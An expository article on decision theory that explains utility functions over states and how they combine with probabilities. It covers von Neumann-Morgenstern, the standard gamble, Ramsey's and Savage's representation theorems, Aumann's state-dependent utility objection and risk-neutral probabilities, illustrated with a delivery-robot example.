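# Utility functions over states and their analogy with probability distributions

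## What a utility function over states is and how it combines with probabilities

In decision theory, a utility function over states assigns each way things might turn out a number representing how desirable it is to an agent, such as a person, company or machine. A probability distribution over the same states assigns each a number representing how likely it is. These probabilities are nonnegative and sum to 1. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, combines the two functions. An agent who follows it ranks the available acts by the average utility of the states each might bring about, weighting each state by its probability given the act.

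Making a choice requires both functions. A driver deciding whether to set out needs to know how likely the road is to be blocked and how much the meeting matters. Because the two functions are used together and assign numbers to the same set of states, philosophers, economists and engineers have long wondered how similar they are. Some inferred both sets of numbers from the same choices, some gave them the same mathematical form, and a few expressed a utility as a probability or as the logarithm of one.

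The meaning of "utility" has changed over time. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* recounts, that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, while a pauper could not. The ticket's average payout is 10,000 ducats for both men, so they should be averaging something other than money. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill took utility to be pleasure. Most decision theorists now treat it as a measure of preference, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* includes everything that moves the agent to act, from bodily cravings to moral commitments. A mother who takes on hardship for her children may be maximizing expected utility in this sense, since the theory doesn't restrict her utilities to her own welfare. Russell and Song, in *Rational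 Decisions*, a lecture for an artificial intelligence course at Berkeley, define utilities as functions from states of the world to real numbers. On their account, engineers specify the utilities and the machine's behaviour follows from them.

### States, events, acts and lotteries

Much of the vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) calls the object that a person is uncertain about "the world", and a state is a description of it that leaves out nothing relevant. If the world is a dozen eggs, any of which may be rotten, there are 2¹², or 4,096, states. An event is a set of states. The event "exactly one egg is rotten" contains 12 states, and "at least one egg is rotten" contains 4,095. A person who cares only about the one brown egg in the dozen can use a smaller world of two states, each of which combines 2,048 states of the larger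 one. A state therefore only has to describe what matters to the choice at hand.

Savage defines an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state. His example is a cook with five good eggs already in the bowl and a sixth of unknown quality. Breaking the sixth into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first protects the other five but leaves a saucer to wash. Throwing it away guarantees a five-egg omelet but may waste a good egg. The cook cannot control whether the egg is good, so choosing an act means choosing a pair of consequences, one for each state.

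Savage put probabilities on states of the world and utilities on consequences. Writers on artificial intelligence mostly use "state" for the thing that has the utility. In *Making Simple Decisions*, a set of course slides from the University of Washington, U maps a state to a number that measures its desirability, and an action has several possible result states, each with a probability. The two conventions differ less than they seem to, because a description of everything relevant includes what the agent did and what resulted. For example, "the egg was good, the cook broke it into the bowl, and there is a six-egg omelet" is a state in this wider sense, and it can have both a probability and a utility. From here on, "state" has the wider sense, except where Savage's distinction between states and consequences matters.

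A lottery is a gamble that yields each of several outcomes with a given probability. *Preferences and Utility*, part of a textbook on artificial intelligence, writes a lottery as a list, [p₁: o₁, p₂: o₂, …], whose probabilities sum to 1, and allows an outcome to be another lottery. An act with uncertain results amounts to a lottery over states.

A delivery robot can take either of two routes to a customer. Its designers care about three states: the parcel arrives on time, it arrives late, or the robot loses it.

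| | On time | Late | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Probability, fast route | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Probability, slow route | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

### The expected-utility rule

The expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

where the sum runs over all the states *s*, and P(s | a) is the probability of *s* given that the agent performs *a*. For the robot this gives

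EU(fast) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

EU(slow) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.695

and so the robot should take the fast route.

Now suppose the designers decide that lateness bothers them less than they had thought, and raise the utility of "late" to 0.9. The probabilities stay the same, but the slow route's expected utility rises to 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.865, so the robot should take it. (The switch happens once the utility of "late" passes about 0.82.) Alternatively, suppose "late" stays at 0.7 but the fast route's risk of loss rises from 0.2 to 0.35. The fast route's expected utility falls to 0.65, below the slow route's 0.695, so the robot should again take the slow route. Changing either the utilities or the probabilities can change the robot's choice, and an observer who sees only that it switched routes can't tell which changed.

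The bar in P(s | a) marks a conditional probability. The probability of A given B is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Suppose that, of the days when the robot takes the fast route, 40% have a traffic warning and 14% have both a warning and a lost parcel. The chance of loss given a warning is then 0.14 / 0.40 = 0.35, the same probability that led the robot to take the slow route above. On days without a warning, the chance of loss is 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.1, and the fast route has an expected utility of 0.9.

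Conditioning on an act is more contentious than conditioning on a warning. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used the same ratio for acts. The standard case against this is Robert Nozick's Newcomb problem (1969), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $1 million in a closed box if she expected the player to take only that box, and nothing in it if she expected the player also to take an open box holding $1,000. By Jeffrey's ratio, taking only the closed box has the higher expected utility, because doing so is strong evidence that the box holds the million. But whatever the closed box holds, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Causal decision theorists therefore define P(s | a) using the probabilities of things the agent can't influence, following a proposal of Savage's. The two definitions agree when the act carries no information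 about those things and, together with them, determines the outcome. The robot's choice of route presumably carries no information about the traffic, so its expected utilities are the same under either definition.

### The von Neumann and Morgenstern theorem

The figure of 0.7 for "late" still needs a justification, because 0.9 would also put "late" between "on time" and "lost" but would lead to a different route. In the early twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto held that a person's choices reveal only an order of preference. If that were so, any numbers in the right order would do equally well, and the robot's problem would have no answer.

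Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices made under uncertainty carry more information than choices between sure things. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of the idea in 1944, in which the probabilities are given from the start, like those of a fair coin. They worked out what an agent's preferences between lotteries must be like for a utility function to exist. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists five conditions:

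- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who prefers A to B, and B to C, prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in preference, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse. No state is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
- Independence: an agent who likes A at least as much as B still does so after someone mixes the same chance of the same third thing into each.
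- Reduction: only the final prizes and their overall probabilities count. It makes no difference whether the gamble has one stage or five.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a function U such that the agent ranks all lotteries by their expected utility. They also proved that U is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Any other function whose expected value ranks the lotteries the same way has the form aU + b, with a greater than 0, called a positive affine transformation of U.

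The robot example shows why such a change is harmless. Multiplying the robot's utilities by 50 and subtracting 20 makes "on time" 30, "late" 15 and "lost" −20. The fast route now has an expected utility of 20 and the slow route 14.75, so their order is unchanged. Multiplying every utility by 50 multiplies each act's expected utility by 50, and because the probabilities sum to 1, subtracting 20 from every utility then lowers each expected utility by 20. The ratios between intervals also stay the same: on either scale, the step from "lost" to "late" is 70% of the step from "lost" to "on time". Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degree sizes, but a temperature rise that is twice another in Celsius is also twice as large in Fahrenheit.

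The theorem is only as convincing as its conditions. One of them, transitivity, has a well-known defence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Russell and Song point out that it would pay a cent to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It would then have C again, be three cents poorer, and be willing to repeat the same trades.

Independence is less accurate, at least as a description of how people choose. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 0.10 chance of $2.5 million, a 0.89 chance of $1 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 0.10 chance of $2.5 million to a 0.11 chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. If U($0) is zero, the first preference implies that 0.11 × U($1m) is greater than 0.10 × U($2.5m),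 and the second implies the reverse. *Preferences and Utility* attributes the conflict to the 0.89 chance that the options in each pair share, of $1 million in the first pair and of nothing in the second. Under independence, this shared chance should not affect the choice. People evidently place a special value on certainty. Anyone who still finds both choices sensible after seeing the algebra has a reason to reject expected utility as a standard of rationality, as well as a description of behavior.

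The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent stores utilities anywhere. Russell and Song mention a lookup table for perfect tic-tac-toe, which would pick the same moves as an expected-utility maximizer but contain no utilities or probabilities. Arbital's *Utility function* warns against the related mistake of thinking that an agent that pursues chocolate ice cream is after some further substance called utility. The utility measures how strongly the agent pursues the ice cream compared with other things.

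### The standard gamble

Continuity also supplies a way of measuring utilities, the standard gamble. For the robot's designers it would go as follows.

1. Pick the best state and the worst, here "on time" and "lost", and give them utilities of 1 and 0. The zero and the unit are free choices, so nothing is at stake yet.
2. Offer the designers "late" for certain, against a gamble with a chance p of "on time" and 1 − p of "lost".
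3. Vary p. At 0.5 they would sooner have the late parcel. At 0.9 they would sooner gamble.
4. Close in on the value of p at which they don't mind which they get. Say it is 0.7.

If the agent is indifferent between the two options, they have the same expected utility, so U(late) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. On a scale from 0 to 1, the utility of a state is therefore the probability at which the agent would be indifferent between that state and a gamble that gives the best state with that probability and the worst state otherwise. In Russell and Song's example, the choice is between paying $50 for certain and taking a gamble with a 0.999999 chance of no change and a 0.000001 chance of instant death. If someone is indifferent between the two, paying $50 has a utility of 0.999999 for them.

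The same method works on whole lotteries, and *Preferences and Utility* uses it to prove its version of the theorem. If we replace "late" in the slow route with the gamble that the designers like equally well, the route can end only in "on time", with probability 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.695, or "lost", with probability 0.305. The fast route already has only these two results, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so anybody who prefers a larger chance of the better state will take it. On this scale, the expected utility of an act is the probability of the best state after every intermediate state has been replaced with an equivalent gamble, so maximizing expected utility means making that probability as large as possible.

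The 0.7 is a utility and doesn't depend on how likely the parcel is to be late, which is 0.85 on the slow route and zero on the fast one. Each state's utility comes from its own two-way gamble, so the three utilities don't have to sum to 1. Here they sum to 1.7, so they don't form a probability distribution over the states.

The number also depends on the choice of end points. The designers might notice a fourth state, "early", and be indifferent between "on time" for certain and a 0.8 chance of "early" with a 0.2 chance of "lost". On the old scale "early" then has a utility of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, which can't be a probability. If they make "early" the new top of the scale, the utilities can be read as probabilities again, with "on time" at 0.8 and "late" at 0.56. This rescaling requires a best state. If for every state there were another that was better by the same amount, no scale from 0 to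 1 could include them all and preserve the relative sizes of the differences between them. Philosophers disagree about whether rational utilities can be like that.

The method is somewhat circular, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* admits and defends. The interviewer assumes that the respondent takes the stated chances at face value and ranks gambles by expected utility, then works backwards from the respondent's preferences to the utilities. Most measurement of hidden quantities relies on some such assumption, but here the assumption can visibly fail. A respondent who would refuse every gamble with any chance of "lost" has no indifference point, and the answers of one with Allais's preferences may imply different utilities for "late" when the interviewer changes the gambles.

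### Where utilities and probabilities differ

Probability has a fixed scale, with 1 for a certain event and 0 for an impossible one, so it makes sense to call one event twice as likely as another. Utility has no fixed scale, so calling one state "twice as good" as another has no such meaning. On the robot's original scale "on time" has about 1.4 times the utility of "late", and on the rescaled version it has exactly twice the utility. This difference remains even when a theorist derives both functions from the same preferences. *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation* notes that in Savage's theorem the preferences determine the probabilities uniquely but the utilities only up to a positive affine transformation.

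If two events exclude each other, the probability of getting one or the other is the sum of their probabilities, but the utility of getting one or the other is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability. On the slow route, the parcel arrives on time with probability 0.1 and late with probability 0.85, so the probability that it arrives at all is 0.1 + 0.85 = 0.95. The utility of "the parcel arrives" is then (0.1 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.7) / 0.95, or about 0.73, which is between the utilities of arriving late and arriving on time. Adding the utilities would give 1.7, which would absurdly make arriving at all better than arriving on time. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a picnic. If two parks would suit you equally well, the news that the picnic will be in one or the other is no better than the news that it will be in a particular one.

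Widening an event never lowers its probability, but it can lower its utility. On the fast route, "on time" has a probability of 0.8 and a utility of 1, while the wider event "on time or lost" has a probability of 1 and a utility of 0.8.

The average also depends on the probabilities. On the fast route, every parcel that arrives is on time, so "the parcel arrives" has a utility of 1 rather than 0.73, even though the designers' tastes are the same for both routes. The utility of an event therefore depends partly on beliefs, and Jeffrey built a theory on this fact.

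A fully described state has no such mixture, so its utility does not change when probabilities do. When the traffic warning raises the probability of "lost" from 0.2 to 0.35, the utility of "lost" remains 0. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the term "intrinsic utility function" for the numbers on states that settle everything the agent cares about, and holds that any such function is compatible with any set of beliefs. The idea goes back to David Hume, who held that no evidence about the world could show a basic desire to be mistaken.

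It therefore matters whether a state's description is full. Suppose the designers had raised the utility of "late" from 0.7 to 0.9 because they learned that the customer doesn't mind waiting. Then "late" was an event containing two states rather than a single state. The two might be "late, customer annoyed" at 0.5 and "late, customer untroubled" at 0.9, which average 0.7 if they are equally likely. The news raised that average to 0.9 by raising the probability of the untroubled customer to 1, without changing the utility of either state. A state's utility would have changed only if the designers had come to care less about lateness itself, with no new information.

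### Final states and the states that lead to them

People also value things as means to an outcome. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay on the distinction between ends and means, gives the example of someone whose sister has pneumonia. The outcome "sister lives" has a utility of 1 and "sister dies" has a utility of 0. She lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't, so giving it has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. The penicillin has no utility of its own. If the sibling came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, they would no longer want to give it, but would want to save their sister as much as before. The essay compares utility and expected utility to two data types in a programming language. Both are real numbers, but they are different kinds of quantity, as wind speed and temperature are.

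The robot also passes through intermediate states. Suppose its route crosses a bridge, from which it delivers on time with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses the parcel. Being at the bridge is then worth 0.9. If news comes that the bridge is closed and the detour is certain to make the parcel late, being at the bridge is worth 0.7. This value changes even though the utilities of the final states stay the same, because it is an expected utility calculated from where the robot may go next.

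In principle, an agent doesn't need to assign values to intermediate states. Savage treated a whole plan as one act, so that "break the egg into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" is a single option with its own consequence in each state. He called the extreme version, choosing one policy for the rest of one's life, utterly ridiculous, and thought people couldn't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way. An agent that can't survey every plan has to use the values of intermediate states as a shortcut, which works only as long as the beliefs behind those values hold. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of someone who wants to get into the car to buy chocolate at the supermarket, but wouldn't rip the door off with a steam shovel to do it.

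## Recovering belief and desire from choices: Ramsey, Savage and Aumann's objection

The standard gamble works only when the chances are known, as in a casino. A farmer deciding whether to cover seedlings tonight doesn't know the exact chance of frost, and the decision depends on both how likely frost seems and how much the seedlings matter. In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to recover an agent's probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences, without knowing either at the start.

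### Ramsey's method

Ramsey introduced the idea with a traveller at a crossroads who thinks, but isn't sure, that one of the roads is right. Someone who could give directions is standing some way off. The more confident the traveller is, the shorter the detour they will make to ask. Suppose reaching the right place is worth 10, reaching the wrong one is worth 2, and the longest detour the traveller would make reduces the value of the trip by 2. Asking then guarantees 10 − 2 = 8. Walking on is worth 10P + 2(1 − P), where P is the traveller's degree of belief that the road is right. At the longest acceptable detour the two are equal, so P is 0.75.

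This calculation assumes the utilities are already known, and sums of money would be a poor substitute for them. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti measured beliefs by the bets people would accept, but Baccelli (2015) notes in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that this method works only for people who are neutral towards risk. For most people a second $100 is worth less than the first, and they may turn down a bet for that reason rather than because they doubt they would win.

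Ramsey therefore measured utilities first, using what he called an ethically neutral proposition. This is a proposition whose truth the agent does not care about for its own sake, so two worlds that differ only in whether it is true are equally good to the agent. *Preference*, a chapter of lecture notes on decision theory, gives the example "the number of stars is even".

Ramsey also needed the agent to believe the proposition to degree one half, and he found a way to test for this without using numbers. Suppose someone would rather have a trip to Rome than a book. Offer her a choice between "Rome if the number of stars is even, the book if it is odd" and "the book if it is even, Rome if it is odd". She would choose the first gamble if she thought an even number more likely, and the second if she thought an odd number more likely. If she is indifferent between the gambles, she believes to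 degree 1/2 that the number is even.

The proposition can now do the job of a fair coin. If she is indifferent between "A if even, D if odd" and "B if even, C if odd", then

½U(A) + ½U(D) = ½U(B) + ½U(C)

and so U(A) − U(B) = U(C) − U(D). The step in utility from B up to A is the same size as the step from D up to C. By comparing enough such steps, Ramsey could build a scale. Give the book a utility of 0 and Rome a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between a good dinner and a gamble on the stars for Rome or the book, the dinner has a utility of 0.5. If she is indifferent between a concert and a gamble on the stars for Rome or the dinner, the concert has a utility of 0.75.

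Degrees of belief in other propositions follow. Suppose she is indifferent between A for certain and "B if p, C if not", where she prefers B to C. Then U(A) = P(p)U(B) + (1 − P(p))U(C), which rearranges to

P(p) = (U(A) − U(C)) / (U(B) − U(C))

If she is indifferent between the concert and "Rome if it rains here tomorrow, the book if not", her degree of belief in rain is (0.75 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.75. The traveller's 0.75 comes from the same formula, as (8 − 2) / (10 − 2). Ramsey also proved that if a person's preferences meet his conditions, their degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out that the definition already assumes one of those laws, that the probabilities of p and not-p sum to 1.

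Ramsey put three utilities into the equation and obtained a probability. The arbitrary zero and unit of utility cancel out of the ratio on the right, so they don't affect the probability. The standard gamble uses the same equation in the other direction. An interviewer states the probability p, sets U(B) at 1 and U(C) at 0, and obtains U(A) = p.

Philosophers have often questioned whether there are enough ethically neutral propositions for Ramsey's system, which depends on at least one. Edward Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, gives a Ramsey-style theorem that does not require them.

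### Savage's theorem

Savage published his method in 1954, in the first edition of *Foundations of Statistics*. He derived the probabilities first and then the utilities, the opposite order from Ramsey.

Suppose someone can choose between $100 if it rains tomorrow and $100 if her train is late, with nothing otherwise. If she chooses rain, Savage concludes that she thinks rain more probable. Enough such choices put all events in order of likelihood. Comparing each event with combinations of many equally likely outcomes turns the order into numbers. Ten tosses of a coin that she considers fair have 1,024 possible sequences. If she thinks rain more likely than any 614 of them together and less likely than any 615, her probability of rain must be very close to 0.6. More tosses narrow the range further, and Savage's axioms require infinitely many states so that it can be narrowed without limit.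 Once every event has a probability, every act is a lottery, and a construction like von Neumann and Morgenstern's gives the utilities.

The result is that an agent whose preferences satisfy Savage's axioms ranks each act *f* by

Σ P(s) × U(f(s))

where f(s) is the consequence of the act in state *s*. This is the sum for a finite number of states, and Savage used the corresponding integral. The utility in the formula depends on the consequence and not on the state in which the agent receives it. If $100 has a utility of 5 when it rains, it has a utility of 5 when it doesn't.

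Two of the axioms support this. Savage's third postulate says that someone who prefers one consequence to another also prefers it given any event that matters to her choices. His fourth says that the size of the prize doesn't affect which of two events she would rather bet on. Savage knew that preferences between ordinary goods can violate the third. A person may have to buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before finding out whether a picnic will be near water, and which one is better depends on where the picnic is. Savage advised describing the consequences more fully, for example as a swim with friends, or an afternoon on the beach holding a useless racket.

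Without an assumption like this, her bet on rain has two possible explanations. She may think rain is more likely than a late train, or she may have more use for $100 when it rains, perhaps because she would take a taxi.

### Mr. Smith's bets

Robert Aumann put this difficulty to Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann 1987). The economist Jacques Drèze printed their correspondence as an appendix to one of his essays. Aumann, a mathematician who later won the Nobel prize in economics, had published a simpler theorem of the same kind with Frank Anscombe in 1963. In his example, Mr. Smith's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that she may not survive. In Baccelli's retelling, the operation will either cure her or kill her, and Mr. Smith is a surgeon. His wife wants to know what he honestly thinks of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist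 to find out from his bets.

Suppose Mr. Smith thinks that his wife is as likely to live as to die, and that an extra dollar would be worth half as much to him if she died. Let a dollar be worth 1 to him if she lives and ½ if she dies. A ticket paying $100 if she lives is then worth ½ × 100 = 50 to him, and a ticket paying $100 if she dies is worth ½ × 50 = 25. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to him either way will notice that he values the first ticket twice as much as the second, and infer that he thinks the probability that she will live is 2/3.

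Paying out a dollar whatever happens lowers his expected utility by ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75, so he will pay up to 50 / 0.75, or $66.67, for the first ticket and up to $33.33 for the second. These prices sum to $100 and match those of a man who values money the same in both cases and believes the chances are 2/3 and 1/3. His preferences also satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so nothing in his betting would make the observer suspicious. Mrs. Smith may be deciding whether to have the operation, and she would get the wrong probability from his bets.

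Many other combinations of belief and utility would produce the same bets:

| | P(lives) | P(dies) | Worth of $1 if she lives | Worth of $1 if she dies | Ratio of the products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Smith as he is | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 to 1 |
| As the observer sees him | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| A gloomier husband | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/4 | 2 to 1 |

The general rule is simple. Let U(x, s) be the utility of prize *x* in state *s*, and choose any positive number k(s) for each state. Now define

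P′(s) = P(s)k(s) / K and U′(x, s) = U(x, s) / k(s)

where K is the sum of P(s)k(s) over all the states, which makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The k(s) cancels when the two are multiplied, so every product P′(s)U′(x, s) is the old product divided by the same K, and the agent ranks all acts as before. Setting k at 1 for survival and ½ for death turns the first row of the table into the second, and setting it at 1 and 2 turns the first row into the third. Choices therefore determine only the product of probability and state-dependent utility.

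Choices do not completely fix even the product of probability and utility. Adding a constant to all the utilities in one state changes the expected utility of every bet by the same amount and so changes no choice between bets. Mr. Smith's grief at his wife's death could be any size without affecting his bets, which reveal only how much difference money would make to him in each state.

Without the axiom of state-independence, Anscombe and Aumann's theorem gives each state its own utility function, u<sub>s</sub>, and values an act by adding up its utilities across states, with no probabilities in the formula. The axiom requires these functions to have the same shape, so that u<sub>s</sub> = b<sub>s</sub>u + a<sub>s</sub> for a single function u. The theorem then defines the probability of each state as its b<sub>s</sub> divided by the sum of the b<sub>s</sub> over all states. For Mr. Smith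 the two coefficients are ½ and ¼, which gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Each coefficient combines his belief with the effect of the state on what money is worth to him, but the theorem treats all of it as belief.

Savage's proof that the probabilities are unique assumes that utility doesn't depend on the state. Karni and Schmeidler's *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (1991) keeps Savage's framework but lets utility depend on the event, and the probabilities in its representation are not unique. Baccelli concludes that we can safely infer from the bets only that Mr. Smith gives a probability above zero to any event in which he cares which prize he gets. We can't safely infer that he thinks one event more likely than another.

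The observer would notice a problem in some other versions of the story. Suppose that Mr. Smith would become more cautious as a widower, so that *x* dollars would be worth √x to him if his wife died and *x* if she lived. With $100 at stake, he would rather bet on an event with a probability of 1/10 in which she lives (0.1 × 100 = 10) than on her death (0.5 × 10 = 5). With $9 at stake, he would rather bet on her death (0.5 × 3 = 1.5) than on the other event (0.1 × 9 = 0.9). This reversal violates Savage's fourth postulate, and the bets no longer give a consistent order of likelihood. If he would instead turn to prayer as a widower and find money a burden, he would rather bet on something impossible than on her death, which violates the third postulate.

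But Baccelli's most extreme case satisfies all the axioms. If Mr. Smith would be so devastated by his wife's death that money meant nothing to him, he would pay nothing for a ticket on her death, and the observer would conclude that he is certain she will live. Baccelli compares him with an expert on a country's politics who believes that one candidate will win, but thinks this would be so disastrous that no winnings would matter afterwards. Anyone who relied on the expert's bets would expect that candidate to lose.

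### Savage's reply and other remedies

Savage gave Aumann much the same answer as he had given about the tennis racket. Each consequence Mr. Smith faces combines a sum of money with the fate of his wife, such as "$50 and the operation has failed". Under this description no consequence changes its value from state to state, because none is available in more than one state.

This creates a new difficulty, because Savage's method compares consequences using acts that produce the same consequence in every state. Mr. Smith would have to consider an act that gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even in the states where it fails. Baccelli also objects that the redescription can explain away any violation of the third and fourth postulates, so they no longer rule anything out. It also leaves no way to describe people for whom the value of money depends on their health, a case insurance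 economists routinely study. Baccelli adds that Ramsey's method does no better. If each of its outcomes can occur in only one state, the problem can't be expressed, and if they can occur in several, the problem returns.

Drèze's 1961 remedy relies on people who can influence the events they bet on. His example is an archer. If the archer will receive $100 for missing the target, he has a reason to miss, so his bets are a poor guide to how good he thinks he is. But we can learn about his preferences from whether he tries to hit or miss. Between the prizes that make him try to hit and those that make him try to miss, there should be a pair that leaves him with no reason to prefer either result. Hitting with its prize and missing with its prize then have the same utility, which is a comparison across states that ordinary bets can't provide. The method doesn't work for Mrs. Smith's husband, because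 he can't influence her operation.

In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed asking people how they would choose if they had different beliefs. The decision theorist might tell Mr. Smith to suppose that his wife has a 4/5 chance of survival. Under that supposition, he is indifferent between $10 if she lives and $80 if she dies. If we count a dollar as worth 1 to him if she lives, the first bet is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The second must also be worth 8, so the $80 is worth 40 to him, since 0.2 × 40 = 8. A dollar is therefore worth half as much to him if she dies. His actual bets showed that the probability of survival times the value of a dollar if she lives is twice the corresponding product if she dies. The values of a dollar are already in the ratio 2 to 1, so the two probabilities must be equal, and he believes she has a 1/2 chance of survival.

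The 4/5 was an arbitrary choice. Karni and Philippe Mongin, in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (2000), find that this method doesn't guarantee a unique answer because it depends on such a choice. They prefer an earlier system by Karni and Schmeidler, in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, which relies on people's ability to adjust their preferences when they get new information about how likely each state is. In Baccelli's account of this system, Mr. Smith ranks lotteries over pairs such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded", and his wife's chance of survival may differ between lotteries. All the chances are specified in the lotteries, so his own beliefs play no part, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a single utility scale covering both states. Karni and Mongin show that the resulting probabilities are unique. These probabilities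 can differ from Anscombe and Aumann's even when an agent's preferences look state-independent, as Mr. Smith's do. Karni and Mongin argue that in this case the agent's beliefs are represented by the probabilities from the system they prefer, rather than by Anscombe and Aumann's.

But some of these preferences could never show up in choices. Mr. Smith may well prefer "$100 and the operation has succeeded" to "$0 and the operation has failed", but nobody can offer him that choice. Many economists accept only preferences that show up in choices, a restriction they call revealed preference. Baccelli argues that they can't keep this restriction if they also want to identify beliefs. Even the extra questions don't fully solve the case of the devastated husband. His answers can show that he ignores bets on his wife's death because money would mean nothing to him if she died, rather than because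 he thinks her death impossible. But calculating his probability would still require dividing zero by zero.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the assumption of constant utility is ambiguous. Suppose a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen next month, and a trader is indifferent between three tickets, each of which pays $1 at a different one of these rates. If a dollar is worth the same to her in all three states, she gives each a probability of 1/3. But we could equally well describe the tickets as paying ¥100, ¥125 and ¥150. If a yen is instead worth the same to her in all three states, her probabilities must be about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. Her choices are the same and satisfy the axioms under both descriptions. An observer who assumes that money has constant utility therefore has to choose a currency, and the probabilities he infers depend on that choice.

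The same three researchers found in *Shared Preferences and State-dependent Utilities* (2012) that this matters for group decisions. They asked whether two expected-utility maximizers with different beliefs and values could agree on a compromise that also maximizes expected utility and respects every preference they share. With state-independent utilities, this is possible only under very restrictive conditions. Dropping the requirement of state-independence allows a continuum of compromises, but only because each person's preferences then do so little to determine their probabilities and utilities. When they fixed the utilities with a version of Karni, Schmeidler and Vind's method, such a compromise was again impossible in general.

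### Risk-neutral probabilities

Traders in financial markets routinely work with the products and usually don't need to separate them into probability and utility. Suppose that a boom and a slump are equally likely next year. People will be poorer in a slump, so the value to them of an extra dollar, its marginal utility, will be higher. If it is 1 in a boom and 2 in a slump, the products are ½ × 1 = 0.5 and ½ × 2 = 1. Dividing each by their sum, 1.5, gives 1/3 for the boom and 2/3 for the slump.

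Financial economists call these figures risk-neutral probabilities, because investors who believed them and didn't mind risk would pay the same prices. Ignoring interest, a ticket paying $1 in a boom costs about 33 cents and a ticket paying $1 in a slump about 67 cents. A share that will be worth $120 in a boom and $90 in a slump costs 1/3 × 120 + 2/3 × 90 = $100. Its average value under the true probabilities is $105, and the extra $5 is the investors' reward for holding something that does badly when they most need money.

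An option to buy that share for $100 next year will be worth $20 in a boom and nothing in a slump, so its price is 1/3 × 20, or $6.67, although its average payoff is $10. A trader can confirm this price without an opinion on how likely a slump is. Two-thirds of a share, bought partly with $60 of borrowed money, has the same payoffs once the loan is repaid, and it costs the trader 66.67 − 60 = $6.67. If the option had any other price, someone could make a certain profit by buying the cheaper of the two and selling the other.

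The arithmetic is the same as in Mr. Smith's case, but the error is in the opposite direction. Mr. Smith's bets make him look more hopeful than he is because he cares less about money in the bad state. Investors care more about money in a slump, so anyone who took the prices for a forecast would think investors gave a slump a probability of 2/3. To recover their actual probability of 1/2, an economist needs evidence other than the prices, such as a record of how often slumps occur or an estimate of how much more people value money during one.

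Some decision theorists have suggested doing the same everywhere, giving up on separate probabilities and using only the products, which are enough to predict much of what people do. This is reasonable for someone who sells options or insurance, but Mrs. Smith already has the products and can't answer her question with them.

### What the theorems show about a person's mind

Meacham and Weisberg's objection in *Rejecting Representationalism* would hold even if the probabilities and utilities were unique. A representation theorem shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions can be represented as maximizing expected utility with a particular P and U, but not that the agent has the corresponding beliefs and desires. They point out that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes acquires all of Moriarty's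 beliefs and desires but keeps his own preferences. The theorem would assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before, which would no longer match what he believes and desires.

The philosopher Lyle Zynda had given an example of the gap in 2000. He replaced every probability P with b = 9P + 1, so that an impossible event gets 1 and a certain one gets 10. The new numbers don't add like probabilities. Two exclusive events with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 get 2.8 and 3.7, but the event that one or the other happens gets 5.5 rather than 6.5. Yet an agent who weights each utility by (b − 1)/9 makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximizer, so the choices alone can't show which set of numbers describes the agent's beliefs.

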